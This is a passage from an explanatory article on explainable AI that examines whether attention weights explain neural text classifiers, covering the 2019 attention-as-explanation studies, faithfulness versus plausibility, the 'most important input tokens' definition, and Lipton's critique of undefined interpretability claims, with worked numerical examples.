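# What counts as an explanation in explainable AI: the "most important input tokens" definition and its critics

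## Attention weights and the heatmaps drawn from them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns neural networks, whose predictions come from learned numbers that nobody set by hand. When such a network labels a text, for instance calling a film review negative, a common way to explain the label is to highlight words in the text, with stronger colour for words that supposedly mattered more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still lists one score per token as the most common form of such highlighting. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model receives as one unit of input.

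One source of these scores is the attention weight, a number that many language models already compute when making a prediction. Three studies in 2019 tested whether attention weights explain anything and reached different conclusions. Bastings and Filippova (2020) reviewed the dispute in *The elephant in the interpretability room* and pointed out that all three studies defined an explanation narrowly, as something that identifies the input tokens most important for a prediction. Much of the wider XAI literature stated no definition at all, which Lipton (2016) had already criticised in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Judging the narrow definition requires some knowledge of what an attention weight is, and the model at the centre of the 2019 dispute is small enough to follow from end to end.

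### From a film review to a label

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) includes a film review of about fifty words. The reviewer wonders after fifteen minutes whether to leave the theatre or go to sleep, stays to the end, and concludes "what a waste of time". The paper's classifier outputs 0.01 for this text, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

The software first splits the review into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, here a list of 300 numbers. These vectors start from values learned on other text, which give similar numbers to words used in similar ways. At this stage "waste" has the same vector in every review.

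The vectors then go into a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time and updates a running memory at each step. The bidirectional version makes one pass forward through the text and one backward, and joins the two results at each position. Every token now has a second vector, its hidden state, which depends on the text around it.

A classifier needs one vector for the whole review, and attention is the step that produces it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced the additive form of attention for translation, where the network computes a fresh set of weights over the source sentence for each word of the output. Their formula therefore includes a "query", a vector describing how far the translation has got. A single review with a single label needs no such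 query, and the formula shrinks to the version that *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) gives for Jain and Wallace's classifier:

eᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at position i, and the matrix W and the vectors b and v are learned in training. The first line turns each state into a score eᵢ. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The second line, the softmax, takes the exponential of each score to make it positive, then divides it by the sum of all the exponentials so that the attention weights αᵢ add up to 1.

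The model multiplies each state by its weight and adds up the results, giving one vector, c = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ. It then outputs σ(θ · c), the sigmoid of the dot product of c with a final learned vector θ. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the whole review is "what a waste" and its three tokens have invented attention scores of 1, 0 and 3. The fifth column uses a rearrangement from *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020). Since everything before the sigmoid is a weighted sum, each state hᵢ can be given its own number, rᵢ = θ · hᵢ, and the model's total is the average of these numbers weighted by attention.

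| Token | Score eᵢ | exp(eᵢ) | Weight αᵢ | State's own number rᵢ | αᵢ × rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0 | 0 |
| waste | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | −5.5 | −4.64 |
| Total | | 23.81 | 1.000 | | −4.64 |

The sigmoid of −4.64 is about 0.01, a confident "negative" prediction. The exponential magnifies differences in score, so "waste", which scores 2 points more than "what", gets more than seven times its weight.

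Training adjusts all the learned numbers together, with the single aim of predicting the right labels. Jain and Wallace's classifier for IMDB film reviews learned from 25,000 examples and reached an F1 score of 0.88 (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1). This training does not optimize the attention weights to be informative to a person.

### Colouring in the words

To draw the heatmap, the researcher prints the review and shades each token in proportion to its weight, which takes no further computation. In Jain and Wallace's example, "waste" stands out, and they remark that it is tempting to hold that word largely responsible for the negative label. Many people already interpreted attention weights this way. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky that states the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

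Attention weights are easy to draw as a heatmap because there is exactly one per token, and Bastings and Filippova suspect that this convenience led researchers to interpret attention in terms of input words in the first place. The weights are also part of the model's computation, since each one multiplies a vector that goes into the output. The softmax tends to make the heatmap look clear as well. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, the second of the three studies, Serrano and Smith (2019) note that it typically produces a few large weights and a long tail of tiny ones, which they warn can mislead. Because the weights must add up to 1, some token will have the largest weight unless all of them are equal, even in a review where no single word is decisive.

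Bahdanau and colleagues already treat attention weights as a measure of word importance in their 2014 translation paper. They write that a weight "reflects the importance" of a hidden state for generating the next word. They later plot the weights as a grid of grey squares, with source words against translated words, and read off which positions in the source sentence counted for more. This looks harmless in translation because the brightest squares mostly pair words that translate each other, such as "Area" and "zone". A sentiment label has no such counterpart in the text to check the grid against. Chaszczewicz (2023) writes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that reading attention weights as importance was "abstract and ill-defined" when researchers first took it up.

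### What the weight is attached to

Attention weights apply to hidden states rather than words, and by the attention step each state contains information from elsewhere in the review. The state at "waste" combines a forward pass over the earlier text, including the reviewer's wish to leave the theatre, with a backward pass over "of time" and everything after it. Bahdanau and colleagues chose a bidirectional network so that each state would summarise the words before and after it, though they expected the nearest words to dominate. Jain and Wallace consider this mixing the likely source of the problem. The model computes weights over states that all the words may have influenced, but the heatmap presents those weights as if they belonged to the original words.

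Suppose the weights in the three-token example are still 0.114, 0.042 and 0.844, but the two LSTM passes have spread the negative signal around, so that the states' own numbers are −4.5, −4.5 and −4.6. The total is now −4.58, and the output is again 0.01, with an identical heatmap. But putting all the weight on "a" would have moved the output to 0.5, which is complete indecision, in the first version, and left it at about 0.01 in the second. A person can't tell these two models apart by looking at their heatmaps.

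In real classifiers, information about one word spreads into the states of other words, strongly in some data sets and fairly mildly in others. Tutek and Šnajder computed the prediction that each state would give if it received all the attention. In the sentence they plot, most states gave nearly the same probability as the full model. Averaged over whole data sets, single states of the ordinary classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.89 on news articles, 0.71 on short film-review sentences and 0.63 on the longer IMDB reviews, where 0.5 would mean that a state favoured neither label. They attribute the spreading to training only on labels, which does not require each state to stay faithful to its own word.

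In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how closely the states of an LSTM point in the same direction. They averaged the cosine between each state and the mean state, so a value of 1 would mean that all the states point the same way. On IMDB the average was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. When the states are that similar, very different sets of attention weights produce nearly the same weighted sum.

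Serrano and Smith compared classifiers that used a recurrent network running over the full text with classifiers whose network gave each token access only to its close neighbours. They removed states one after another until the label changed. This took far more removals with the recurrent network, which suggests that it had copied the decisive information from a few words into many states. They conclude that weights on such states do not necessarily correspond neatly to the original tokens.

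Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, the third study and a reply to the first, observe that an input word typically still affects its own state noticeably. A weight of 0.844 on the state at "waste" is therefore some evidence about "waste", but how much depends on the model and the data, and the heatmap does not show it.

### Transformers have many sets of weights

The LSTM classifier computes one set of attention weights for a review, but today's large language models are transformers, which compute many. A transformer is a stack of layers, each taking the results of the previous one as input. Each layer contains several attention mechanisms, called heads, that run side by side, and every head computes a separate set of weights for every position in the text. GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and the 3-billion-parameter version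 of LLaMA 3.2 has 28 layers of 24, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). For a review of fifty tokens, that makes 7,200 sets of weights in GPT-2 and 33,600 in the LLaMA model.

Anyone who wants a heatmap from a transformer must therefore pick a layer, a head and a position, or find a rule for combining them. The choice matters because heads do different things. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a study of BERT, a transformer from 2018, in which some heads attended to a fixed distance along the sentence and others to a particular grammatical relation. A heatmap from such a head would mostly show word order or grammar. Information from different tokens also mixes in the early layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that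 after the first layer, a token's median contribution to the state at its own position was 30.6 per cent, although the token remained the largest single contributor in the first three layers.

The 2019 results do not automatically carry over to transformers. Jain and Wallace drew their firm conclusions about LSTMs with a single attention step, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same design. Serrano and Smith studied more varied models, some with a second attention layer over whole sentences, but they tested only the final attention layer and left out multi-head attention.

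### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of two terms that recur throughout the dispute. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it. If the reason is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on a false account of the model, and they think this may be the worst case.

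The heatmap with "waste" shaded in is highly plausible, but others are not. In Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, Mohankumar and colleagues found that 28.6 per cent of all attention went to punctuation, which made up only 11.0 per cent of the tokens. Few people would accept a full stop as the reason a review is negative. But the model could still have got its information from the state at the full stop, if that state had come to hold a summary of the sentence, and Mohankumar and colleagues suspect something similar. A heatmap can therefore look odd and still accurately show which states the model used, and looking sensible does not guarantee that it shows which words mattered.

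People can judge only a heatmap's plausibility by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that they cannot judge its faithfulness this way, since anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test for faithfulness instead, which requires a more exact definition of it than "reflects the process". According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most treatments still define faithfulness informally or by whichever test they use.

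A *post-hoc explanation* accounts for a prediction after it is made and need not describe the model's mechanism. Lipton's examples include the reasons people give for their own decisions and the saliency maps that researchers compute for image classifiers, which score each part of an input for its influence on the output. Attention weights are harder to classify because the model computes them while making the prediction. They are part of the mechanism, so some researchers have called models with attention "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this label is a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc method.

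## The narrow view: an explanation points at the most important tokens

Bastings and Filippova inferred the narrow definition from the research questions of the three 2019 studies. Under this definition, an explanation "points at the most important input tokens for a prediction (arg max)" and thereby accurately summarises how the model reasoned. The definition has five parts, and researchers who seem to share it often differ on one or two of them. The invented three-token review "what a waste", with attention weights of 0.114, 0.042 and 0.844, illustrates each part.

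| Part | In the definition | For "what a waste" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | one prediction | the output 0.01 ("negative") for this review |
| Unit | the input token | "what", "a", "waste" |
| Relation | importance to the prediction | one score per token, here the attention weight |
| Selection | the top of the ranking | "waste" |
| Claim about the model | the selection accurately summarises its reasoning | the model called the review negative chiefly because of "waste" |

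The explanation covers only one prediction, so a heatmap with "waste" shaded does not show whether the model would also mark down a documentary about nuclear waste. What makes a token important to the prediction is the least settled part of the definition. An importance score is any number a researcher assigns to a token to express how much it mattered to one prediction, and different ways of computing it can rank the same tokens differently.

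The definition doesn't make clear how many tokens to select. In mathematics, "arg max" means the item with the highest value, which is one token unless there is a tie, but Bastings and Filippova write "tokens" and give no number. The number affects whether two explanations agree. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other importance scores using Kendall's τ, which takes the number of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of all pairs. Suppose two rankings of five tokens agree on the top token and reverse the other four. Four of the ten pairs agree and six disagree, so τ is −0.2, which means the rankings are slightly opposed even though the arg max is identical. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention might agree well with other scores on the top few tokens only, but add that the difficulty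 would be deciding how many tokens to count.

The claim about the model's reasoning is the most ambitious part, and a ranking can be correct without supporting it. If three tokens had true importances of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, pointing at the top one would get the ranking right but summarize the decision poorly. Bastings and Filippova take this part from Jacovi and Goldberg, who ask what a model's "reasoning process" is and how to compare two of them, and who found no standard answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that an explanation only approximates the reasoning, so it always loses some information. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful.

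### How attention came to count as explanation

Before 2019, most claims about attention were looser than this. Jain and Wallace list six works from 2015 to 2018 as examples of the claim that attention makes models interpretable, and several of them don't concern words in a text. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) describes a system that writes captions for images, and says its attention weights give "more interpretability" into how the model generates a caption. It supports this by saying that the weights match human intuition very well, which is evidence of plausibility. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *An Interpretable Knowledge Transfer Model for Knowledge Base Completion*, worked on filling in missing facts in a database. Their attention weights connect each type of relation in the database to concepts that several relations share. They call these connections easy to interpret, but the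 connections describe what the model has learned about a relation in general, so they involve no input tokens and don't explain any single prediction.

Medical prediction came closer to the narrow view. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the records of 263,683 patients, who had about 54 visits each on average. Their model gives every visit j an attention weight αⱼ, and the largest weights identify the visits that contributed most. But they warn that α alone tells a reader which visit was influential "but not why", since a visit is a bundle of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. They therefore calculate a contribution for each code k in each visit:

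ω = αⱼ · W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) · xⱼₖ

Here xⱼₖ is 1 if the visit's record contains the code and 0 otherwise, and eₖ is the learned vector for that code. The vector βⱼ is a second set of attention weights, one for each coordinate of the visit's vector, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The matrix W turns the result into a score for the diagnosis. So a code in a heavily weighted visit can contribute nothing, or even count against the diagnosis, and the attention weight alone would not show this.

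The calculation works because each visit's vector depends only on that visit. Choi and colleagues moved the recurrent networks into the part of the model that computes the weights because, they argued, recurrence in the states themselves hinders interpretation. This design avoids the mixing of information that Jain and Wallace would identify as a problem three years later. But the formula holds α and β fixed, although the model computes both from the patient's visits, so it misses any influence that a code has by changing those weights.

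In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) use a model that reads an intensive-care patient's discharge summary and predicts which of about 8,900 standard diagnosis and procedure codes apply. The model computes a separate set of attention weights for each code. To explain a code, they find the position with the highest weight (the arg max) and extract the four words there, plus some context on either side.

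Mullenbach and colleagues then asked a physician to judge such snippets for 100 predicted codes, without knowing which of four methods had produced each one. The physician found the attention snippets informative for 46 codes and highly informative for 22. A much simpler method, which picks the four words most similar to the code's official description, scored 48 and 20. The comparison somewhat favoured the simpler method, because they left out the cases where it found no matching words. Even so, that method uses no information about how the model reached its prediction, so if it satisfies a physician about as well as attention does, the physician's approval is weak evidence that the attention snippet drove the prediction.

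To represent the common view that attention is a way to explain neural models, Jain and Wallace quote part of a sentence from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). The rest of that sentence limits the claim: "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", such as translation or summarisation. The view that Jain and Wallace set out to test was therefore broader than the original claim, which does not cover tasks such as classifying a film review.

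People on both sides of the 2019 dispute had earlier presented attention as explanatory. Jain and Wallace say in a footnote that one of them had done so in 2016, and Sarah Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the reply to them, was the second author of the medical-coding paper. The practice continued after the dispute. Hu and Teng (2021), in *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text*, reused the attention mechanism of Mullenbach and colleagues. They state that the highest weight marks the most important snippet for a code, and so they present that snippet as the explanation.

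### What the three studies asked

Bastings and Filippova say that all three studies were about whether attention weights faithfully represent how responsible each input token is for a prediction. This describes Jain and Wallace well. They thought the earlier literature assumed that highly attended inputs are "responsible" for the output, and as far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated that assumption. They wanted to find out whether the weights show why a model made its prediction, and they warned against using heatmaps to construct "just-so stories". However, they attributed the definition to other people's practice and said it was unclear how anyone is meant to interpret such a heatmap.

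Serrano and Smith took the explanation implied by a heatmap to be "a ranking of importance of the attention layer's input representations", rather than of the input tokens. A representation with more attention is presumably more important to the output than one with less. These representations are hidden states, and in the models with a second attention layer they stand for whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. The paper calls this the "lowest standard" that attention might have to meet and describes Jain and Wallace's question about the original inputs as a higher bar, so even a perfect result on Serrano and Smith's test would not have validated a heatmap of words.

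They also expect the top of a good ranking to contain the smallest set of items that the model needs for its decision, so the number varies from text to text. It could be one sentence for one review and six for another, whereas an arg max would return one sentence each time.

Bastings and Filippova's summary of the three studies fits Wiegreffe and Pinter least well. Wiegreffe and Pinter do write of the "responsibility" of each input token, in nearly the same words as the summary, but they are describing Jain and Wallace's definition. They discuss several other definitions themselves. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, uses "explainability" for a plausible reconstruction of a decision that need not be faithful. Mark Riedl, another computer scientist, compares such explanations to the stories people invent to justify their past actions. Under either definition, a heatmap could explain a prediction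 without identifying the tokens that produced it, and only human judges could say whether it succeeded. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is explanation depends on which definition a person has in mind.

They still designed tests for the stricter reading, in which high attention on certain inputs leads the model to its prediction. The narrow definition therefore fairly describes the question that connects the three studies, though Serrano and Smith asked it about hidden states rather than tokens. It goes too far as a description of what all the researchers believed an explanation to be.

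### The case for a narrow definition

An advantage of a narrow definition is that an explanation can be shown to be false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heatmaps as "claims" about which parts of the input were more relevant than others, and researchers can design stress tests for them. They can erase the supposedly most important tokens and check whether the prediction changes, or erase the least important ones and check that it stays the same. By contrast, it is hard to think of an experiment that would refute the statement that attention gives insight into a model.

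These tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Serrano and Smith describe a case where it fails: a question about sports may contain several sentences that are each enough to classify it correctly, so erasing the most important one does not change the classification. A failed test can therefore result from redundancy in the text rather than a bad explanation. This is a problem with particular tests, though, and researchers can argue about it because the definition is specific enough to test explanations against.

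The narrow view also lets researchers test an explanation without asking people whether they like it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve. A study that measured only how well the users did would rate the system highly, but the narrow definition gives a reason to reject it, because every heatmap is false. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg do not want researchers to grade an explanation against the correct label of a text. A model's mistakes need faithful explanations as much as its successes do, and the faithful explanation of a mistake may look foolish.

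Developers most want to understand a model's mistakes, and even a single important word can help. Li and colleagues erased words from film-review sentences and looked for those whose removal most improved an LSTM classifier's prediction. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, the word was "bonehead". In "i should be enjoying this", from a negative review, it was "enjoying". They found recurring patterns in the errors, including insults used as praise and positive words in sentences about what the reviewer had only hoped for. Developers could use these words to decide what to investigate, although the words alone did not explain how the network had combined them with the rest of the sentence.

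Bastings and Filippova consider a developer to be the typical intended user in this literature, although the papers often do not say so. A developer needs faithfulness more than plausibility, because the model may not work in a way that matches human intuition. Bastings and Filippova see no argument for using attention to find the most important tokens for this user. Saliency methods already existed for computing importance scores for inputs, for example by deleting tokens and observing the output. These methods typically take into account the whole computation from input to prediction, whereas attention weights describe one point in it. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers sometimes check attention against such scores when they could simply use the scores.

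Bastings and Filippova's argument depends on that goal and that user, and they ask researchers to state both. With another goal, attention might be a good explanation. They cite a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues in which people completed a task faster with supervised attention than with random or ordinary attention. The goal was to help people with their own work, which did not require an accurate account of the model. Bastings and Filippova use the narrow definition to decide which tool suits one goal, and they allow other definitions for other goals.

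### Explanation as a collection of features

Two years before the attention dispute, the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gave a similar definition. It defines an explanation as "the collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed to a decision for a given example. A feature is any separate piece of the input. A domain is interpretable if a person can make sense of it, which includes images and text but not lists of numbers such as word vectors. The tutorial gives pixel heatmaps and highlighted text as examples of explanations.

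This definition has the same target as the narrow one, but it covers pixels as well as tokens and includes every feature that contributed, not only the top-ranked ones. It excludes the hidden states that Serrano and Smith ranked, because they are vectors that nobody can read. Someone would first have to translate the ranking of states back into words, and the mixing of information makes that translation unreliable.

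The definitions differ most on whether an explanation must describe the model's reasoning. Montavon and colleagues want a "functional understanding", which characterises how a model's outputs depend on its inputs without trying to describe its inner workings. Bastings and Filippova require an accurate summary of the reasoning process. The two definitions coincide if models that always make the same predictions must also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of faithfulness rely on this assumption, but it is open to doubt because two programs can produce identical outputs by different methods.

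*XAI Handbook* (2021) lists a collection of features alongside three other meanings of "explanation" in AI research: a simpler approximation of a complex model, an assignment of causal responsibility, and a function that turns a less interpretable object into a more interpretable one. It argues that because of this variety, researchers work on different problems and cannot compare their results.

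Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, quote Montavon and colleagues' definition and call it "unnecessarily narrow". Their paper is about matching the explanations an application needs with those a technique can supply. They distinguish identifying the attributes a system used from explaining how it used them. A saliency map only identifies attributes. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through explicit if-then questions, also shows how each attribute affected the result. In the film review, identifying the attributes would pick out the word "waste", and explaining how the system used it might add that the word counts as negative unless "not a" comes before it.

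Sheh and Monteath also want some explanations to cover how the system came to work as it does. They imagine a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map could show which parts of the image led to the error, but the people in charge would also want to know what in the training data caused it, since that might suggest where else the robot would make the same mistake.

The objection is convincing against anyone who offers a list of features as a complete explanation, but it does not make the list wrong or useless. A developer who suspects that a sentiment classifier is relying on a star rating accidentally left in the text needs to know only which tokens mattered. Sheh and Monteath themselves accept that highlighting can help to detect such a problem, and Bastings and Filippova concede that a set of token scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". Some of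 the disagreement is therefore about what the word "explanation" means. Sheh and Monteath observe that researchers who expect only a list of attributes can call neural networks explainable, while those who expect an account of how the network used the attributes may see the same heatmap and disagree.

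## Lipton's criticism: claims of interpretability without a definition

Researchers can compare their definitions of "interpretable" only if they write them down, and in 2016 the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained that few of his colleagues did. He had raised the subject in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 post on the website KDnuggets. He developed the argument in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper that *Communications of the ACM* published in revised form in 2018.

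Lipton observed that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. He reasoned that either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined and claims that use it may have "a quasi-scientific character". If there were one shared definition, researchers would presumably want interpretable models for compatible reasons and would cite similar properties as evidence of interpretability. Lipton surveyed both and found that they varied widely and sometimes conflicted. He concluded that "interpretability" refers to several distinct ideas.

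Lipton's survey doesn't count how many papers leave "interpretability" undefined, and each researcher can use the word clearly even if its meaning varies across the field. If someone calls a model interpretable because it has fewer than ten rules, anyone can check that claim. The charge of quasi-science therefore applies only to researchers who don't state which meaning they intend. Lipton (2017) complains in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that the only proof of interpretability is sometimes an appealing picture, and a heatmap without further evidence fits that description. Gautam (2025) writes in *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* that language researchers still regularly use the term without defining it.

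### Five motives for wanting an interpretable model

The usual way to evaluate a classifier requires only its predictions and the correct labels. Lipton infers that people who also ask for an interpretation want something the test score doesn't measure. He finds five motives in the literature: trust, causality, transferability (whether the model will still work in new conditions), informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

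Lipton illustrates transferability with a model that predicted the probability that a pneumonia patient would die. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The pattern in the records was real, but if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma might receive less treatment and the pattern would no longer hold.

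| Motive | What someone might want to know about the pneumonia model |
|---|---|
| Trust | Does it make mistakes on patients whom a doctor would judge correctly? |
| Causality | Does asthma itself protect patients, or does the extra treatment? |
| Transferability | Will its predictions hold once the hospital uses them to assign treatment? |
| Informativeness | Which earlier patients were most like this one? |
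| Fair and ethical decisions | Does it put some group at a disadvantage, and can a patient challenge its prediction? |

Trust alone has several meanings. If it means confidence that a model will predict well, Lipton argues, a sufficiently accurate model justifies it without any interpretation. The pneumonia model could have justified this kind of trust on past records and still been dangerous in use. Trust can also mean being comfortable letting the model make decisions, which depends on which cases it gets wrong. If it tends to make mistakes only on cases that doctors also get wrong, a hospital does no worse by relying on it.

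To illustrate informativeness, Lipton imagines a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could correctly name one conference, but the student couldn't combine that answer with her own knowledge. A diagnostic model could help a doctor by pointing to similar cases, even if this reveals nothing about how the model works internally.

Fairness can require much more. Lipton discusses proposed European rules under which people could demand an explanation of an automated decision and contest it. He argues that a useful explanation would then have to make falsifiable claims and give the person a way to change the decision if those claims proved false. He found little interpretability research on contesting decisions.

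Suppose the pneumonia model took doctors' notes as input and a heatmap highlighted the word "asthma". This could alert a doctor to an unexpected influence, which would help with transferability. But if the heatmap showed only the size of the influence, it would not show that "asthma" had lowered the predicted risk. Even if it also showed the direction, it would not answer the causal question, because it could not show that extra treatment caused the pattern.

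### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the properties and techniques that researchers offer as evidence of interpretability into two groups. The first, *transparency*, is a person's grasp of how the model itself works, and it has three levels.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the model's learned numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human abilities are limited enough that people should disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with 1,023 yes-or-no questions in ten full levels is too large to take in at once, but each prediction requires only ten answers.

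*Decomposability* requires each part of a model (every input, learned number and calculation) to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a step in a decision tree might test whether a patient's blood pressure is above 150. The requirement rules out models with obscure inputs.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, researchers can prove that training reaches a single solution. They cannot prove this for deep neural networks. Lipton notes that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency.

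The other group consists of post-hoc explanations, of which Lipton lists four common forms:

- **Text.** One system that he describes has a model that chooses actions and a separate model that puts the strategy into words. The second model learned to imitate explanations by human players, so its output can sound right without describing how the first model chose.
- **Visualisation.** Researchers draw what a network has learned, for instance as a map on which inputs that the network represents similarly lie close together.
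- **Local explanation.** A saliency map shows what the output depends on near one particular input.
- **Examples.** A doctor learns that the model classified a tumour as malignant because it resembled certain other tumours.

A token heatmap from a saliency method is a local post-hoc explanation. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of philosophical work on interpretability, also classifies saliency maps as post-hoc. Attention heatmaps belong partly to both groups. An attention weight has a fairly intuitive meaning as a share of a sum, which gives the model a little decomposability, but the hidden states and the learned numbers that produce them have no such meaning. When a researcher assigns the weights to the words and presents them as the reason for one label, the heatmap also serves as a local explanation. Lipton says that his division is not absolute, and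 Wiegreffe and Pinter later used it to discuss attention.

### Why saliency maps can mislead

Many saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input number. Lipton warns that such a map may mislead people about what a model is "focusing on", because the map is valid only near one input. Moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

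A model with two inputs and the output f = x₁ · x₂ shows how this happens. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. When the inputs are 1 and 0.1, the gradients are 0.1 and 1, so x₂ appears ten times as important. When the inputs are 0.1 and 1, the output is still 0.1, but x₁ now appears ten times as important. Each map correctly describes the effect of small changes to its own input, but neither describes the model in general. In a linear model, by contrast, each gradient is the fixed weight of that input, so it is the same everywhere.

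Lipton also worries that researchers who design explanations to satisfy people might, deliberately or not, optimise a method until it produces plausible but misleading ones. He compares this with college admissions and hiring, where reasons such as "leadership" have sometimes disguised racial or gender discrimination. In the 2018 article, he adds that researchers had not said what makes a verbal explanation correct and sometimes just asked people which one they preferred. Asking for preferences measures plausibility but does not test faithfulness.

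### Why linear models are not always more interpretable

Researchers often present linear models as the interpretable alternative to neural networks. Lipton agrees that linear models have more algorithmic transparency. But a linear model with a hundred thousand inputs is not simulatable, and one whose inputs are complicated combinations of the original data is not decomposable. He adds that linear models often need such inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work with raw words or pixels. The neural network's inputs are then more meaningful, although the linear model's training procedure is still more transparent.

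Even a simple linear model can be misread. In Lipton's example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or weak immunity. The following numbers are invented.

| Group | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Others | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
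| Everyone | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

A linear model whose only input is vaccination gives it a weight of +0.03, as if the vaccine raised the risk of flu by 3 percentage points. If the model also has an input for vulnerability, least squares, the standard fitting method, gives vaccination a weight of −0.075. The sign changes because vulnerable people are more likely both to have the vaccine and to catch flu. Someone can understand every number in the first model and still form a false belief about vaccines.

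Lipton warns that a hospital choosing a simpler model to win doctors' trust may get worse predictions and so give worse care. He accepts that transparency can be worth some loss of accuracy, but wants people to justify that loss instead of assuming that the simpler model is the interpretable one.

### Turning the claim into something testable

Lipton proposes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should choose a specific definition and show that the model meets it. Researchers can demonstrate transparency directly. For a post-hoc method, they should state an objective and provide evidence that the method achieves it.

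The sentence "attention makes this model interpretable" could express at least three different claims, for which the numbers below are only illustrations.

| Intended meaning | Testable version | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work out the label of a fifty-token review by hand within an hour. | Give people the review and the model's learned numbers, and time them. |
| The narrow definition | In at least 90 per cent of 1,000 unseen reviews, deleting the token with the most attention changes the output more than deleting a random token does. | Delete the tokens and compare the outputs. |
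| Usefulness to developers | Developers with attention heatmaps find more planted faults in a model than developers without them. | Assign developers to the two groups at random and count the faults they find. |

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. The claim about simulatability is false for the LSTM classifier of film reviews, which performs far too many multiplications for anyone to follow by hand. The claim about deleting tokens could be true, but beating a random token is a low standard. A stricter version would compare attention with a saliency method, the alternative Bastings and Filippova recommend. The claim about developers could hold even if the deletion test failed, since a heatmap may help a developer notice a suspicious word even if it highlights that word for the wrong reason.

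The three attention studies of 2019 largely did what Lipton had asked. Each replaced a loose claim about interpretability with a question that an experiment could answer, which led them to the same narrow definition. But his remedy does not guarantee a good definition. In the 2017 essay, Lipton says that researchers must also decide which definitions are important, and calls this a normative question. A method could reliably find the most important tokens and still do little to help a patient contest a decision.

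### "Interpretability" and "explanation"

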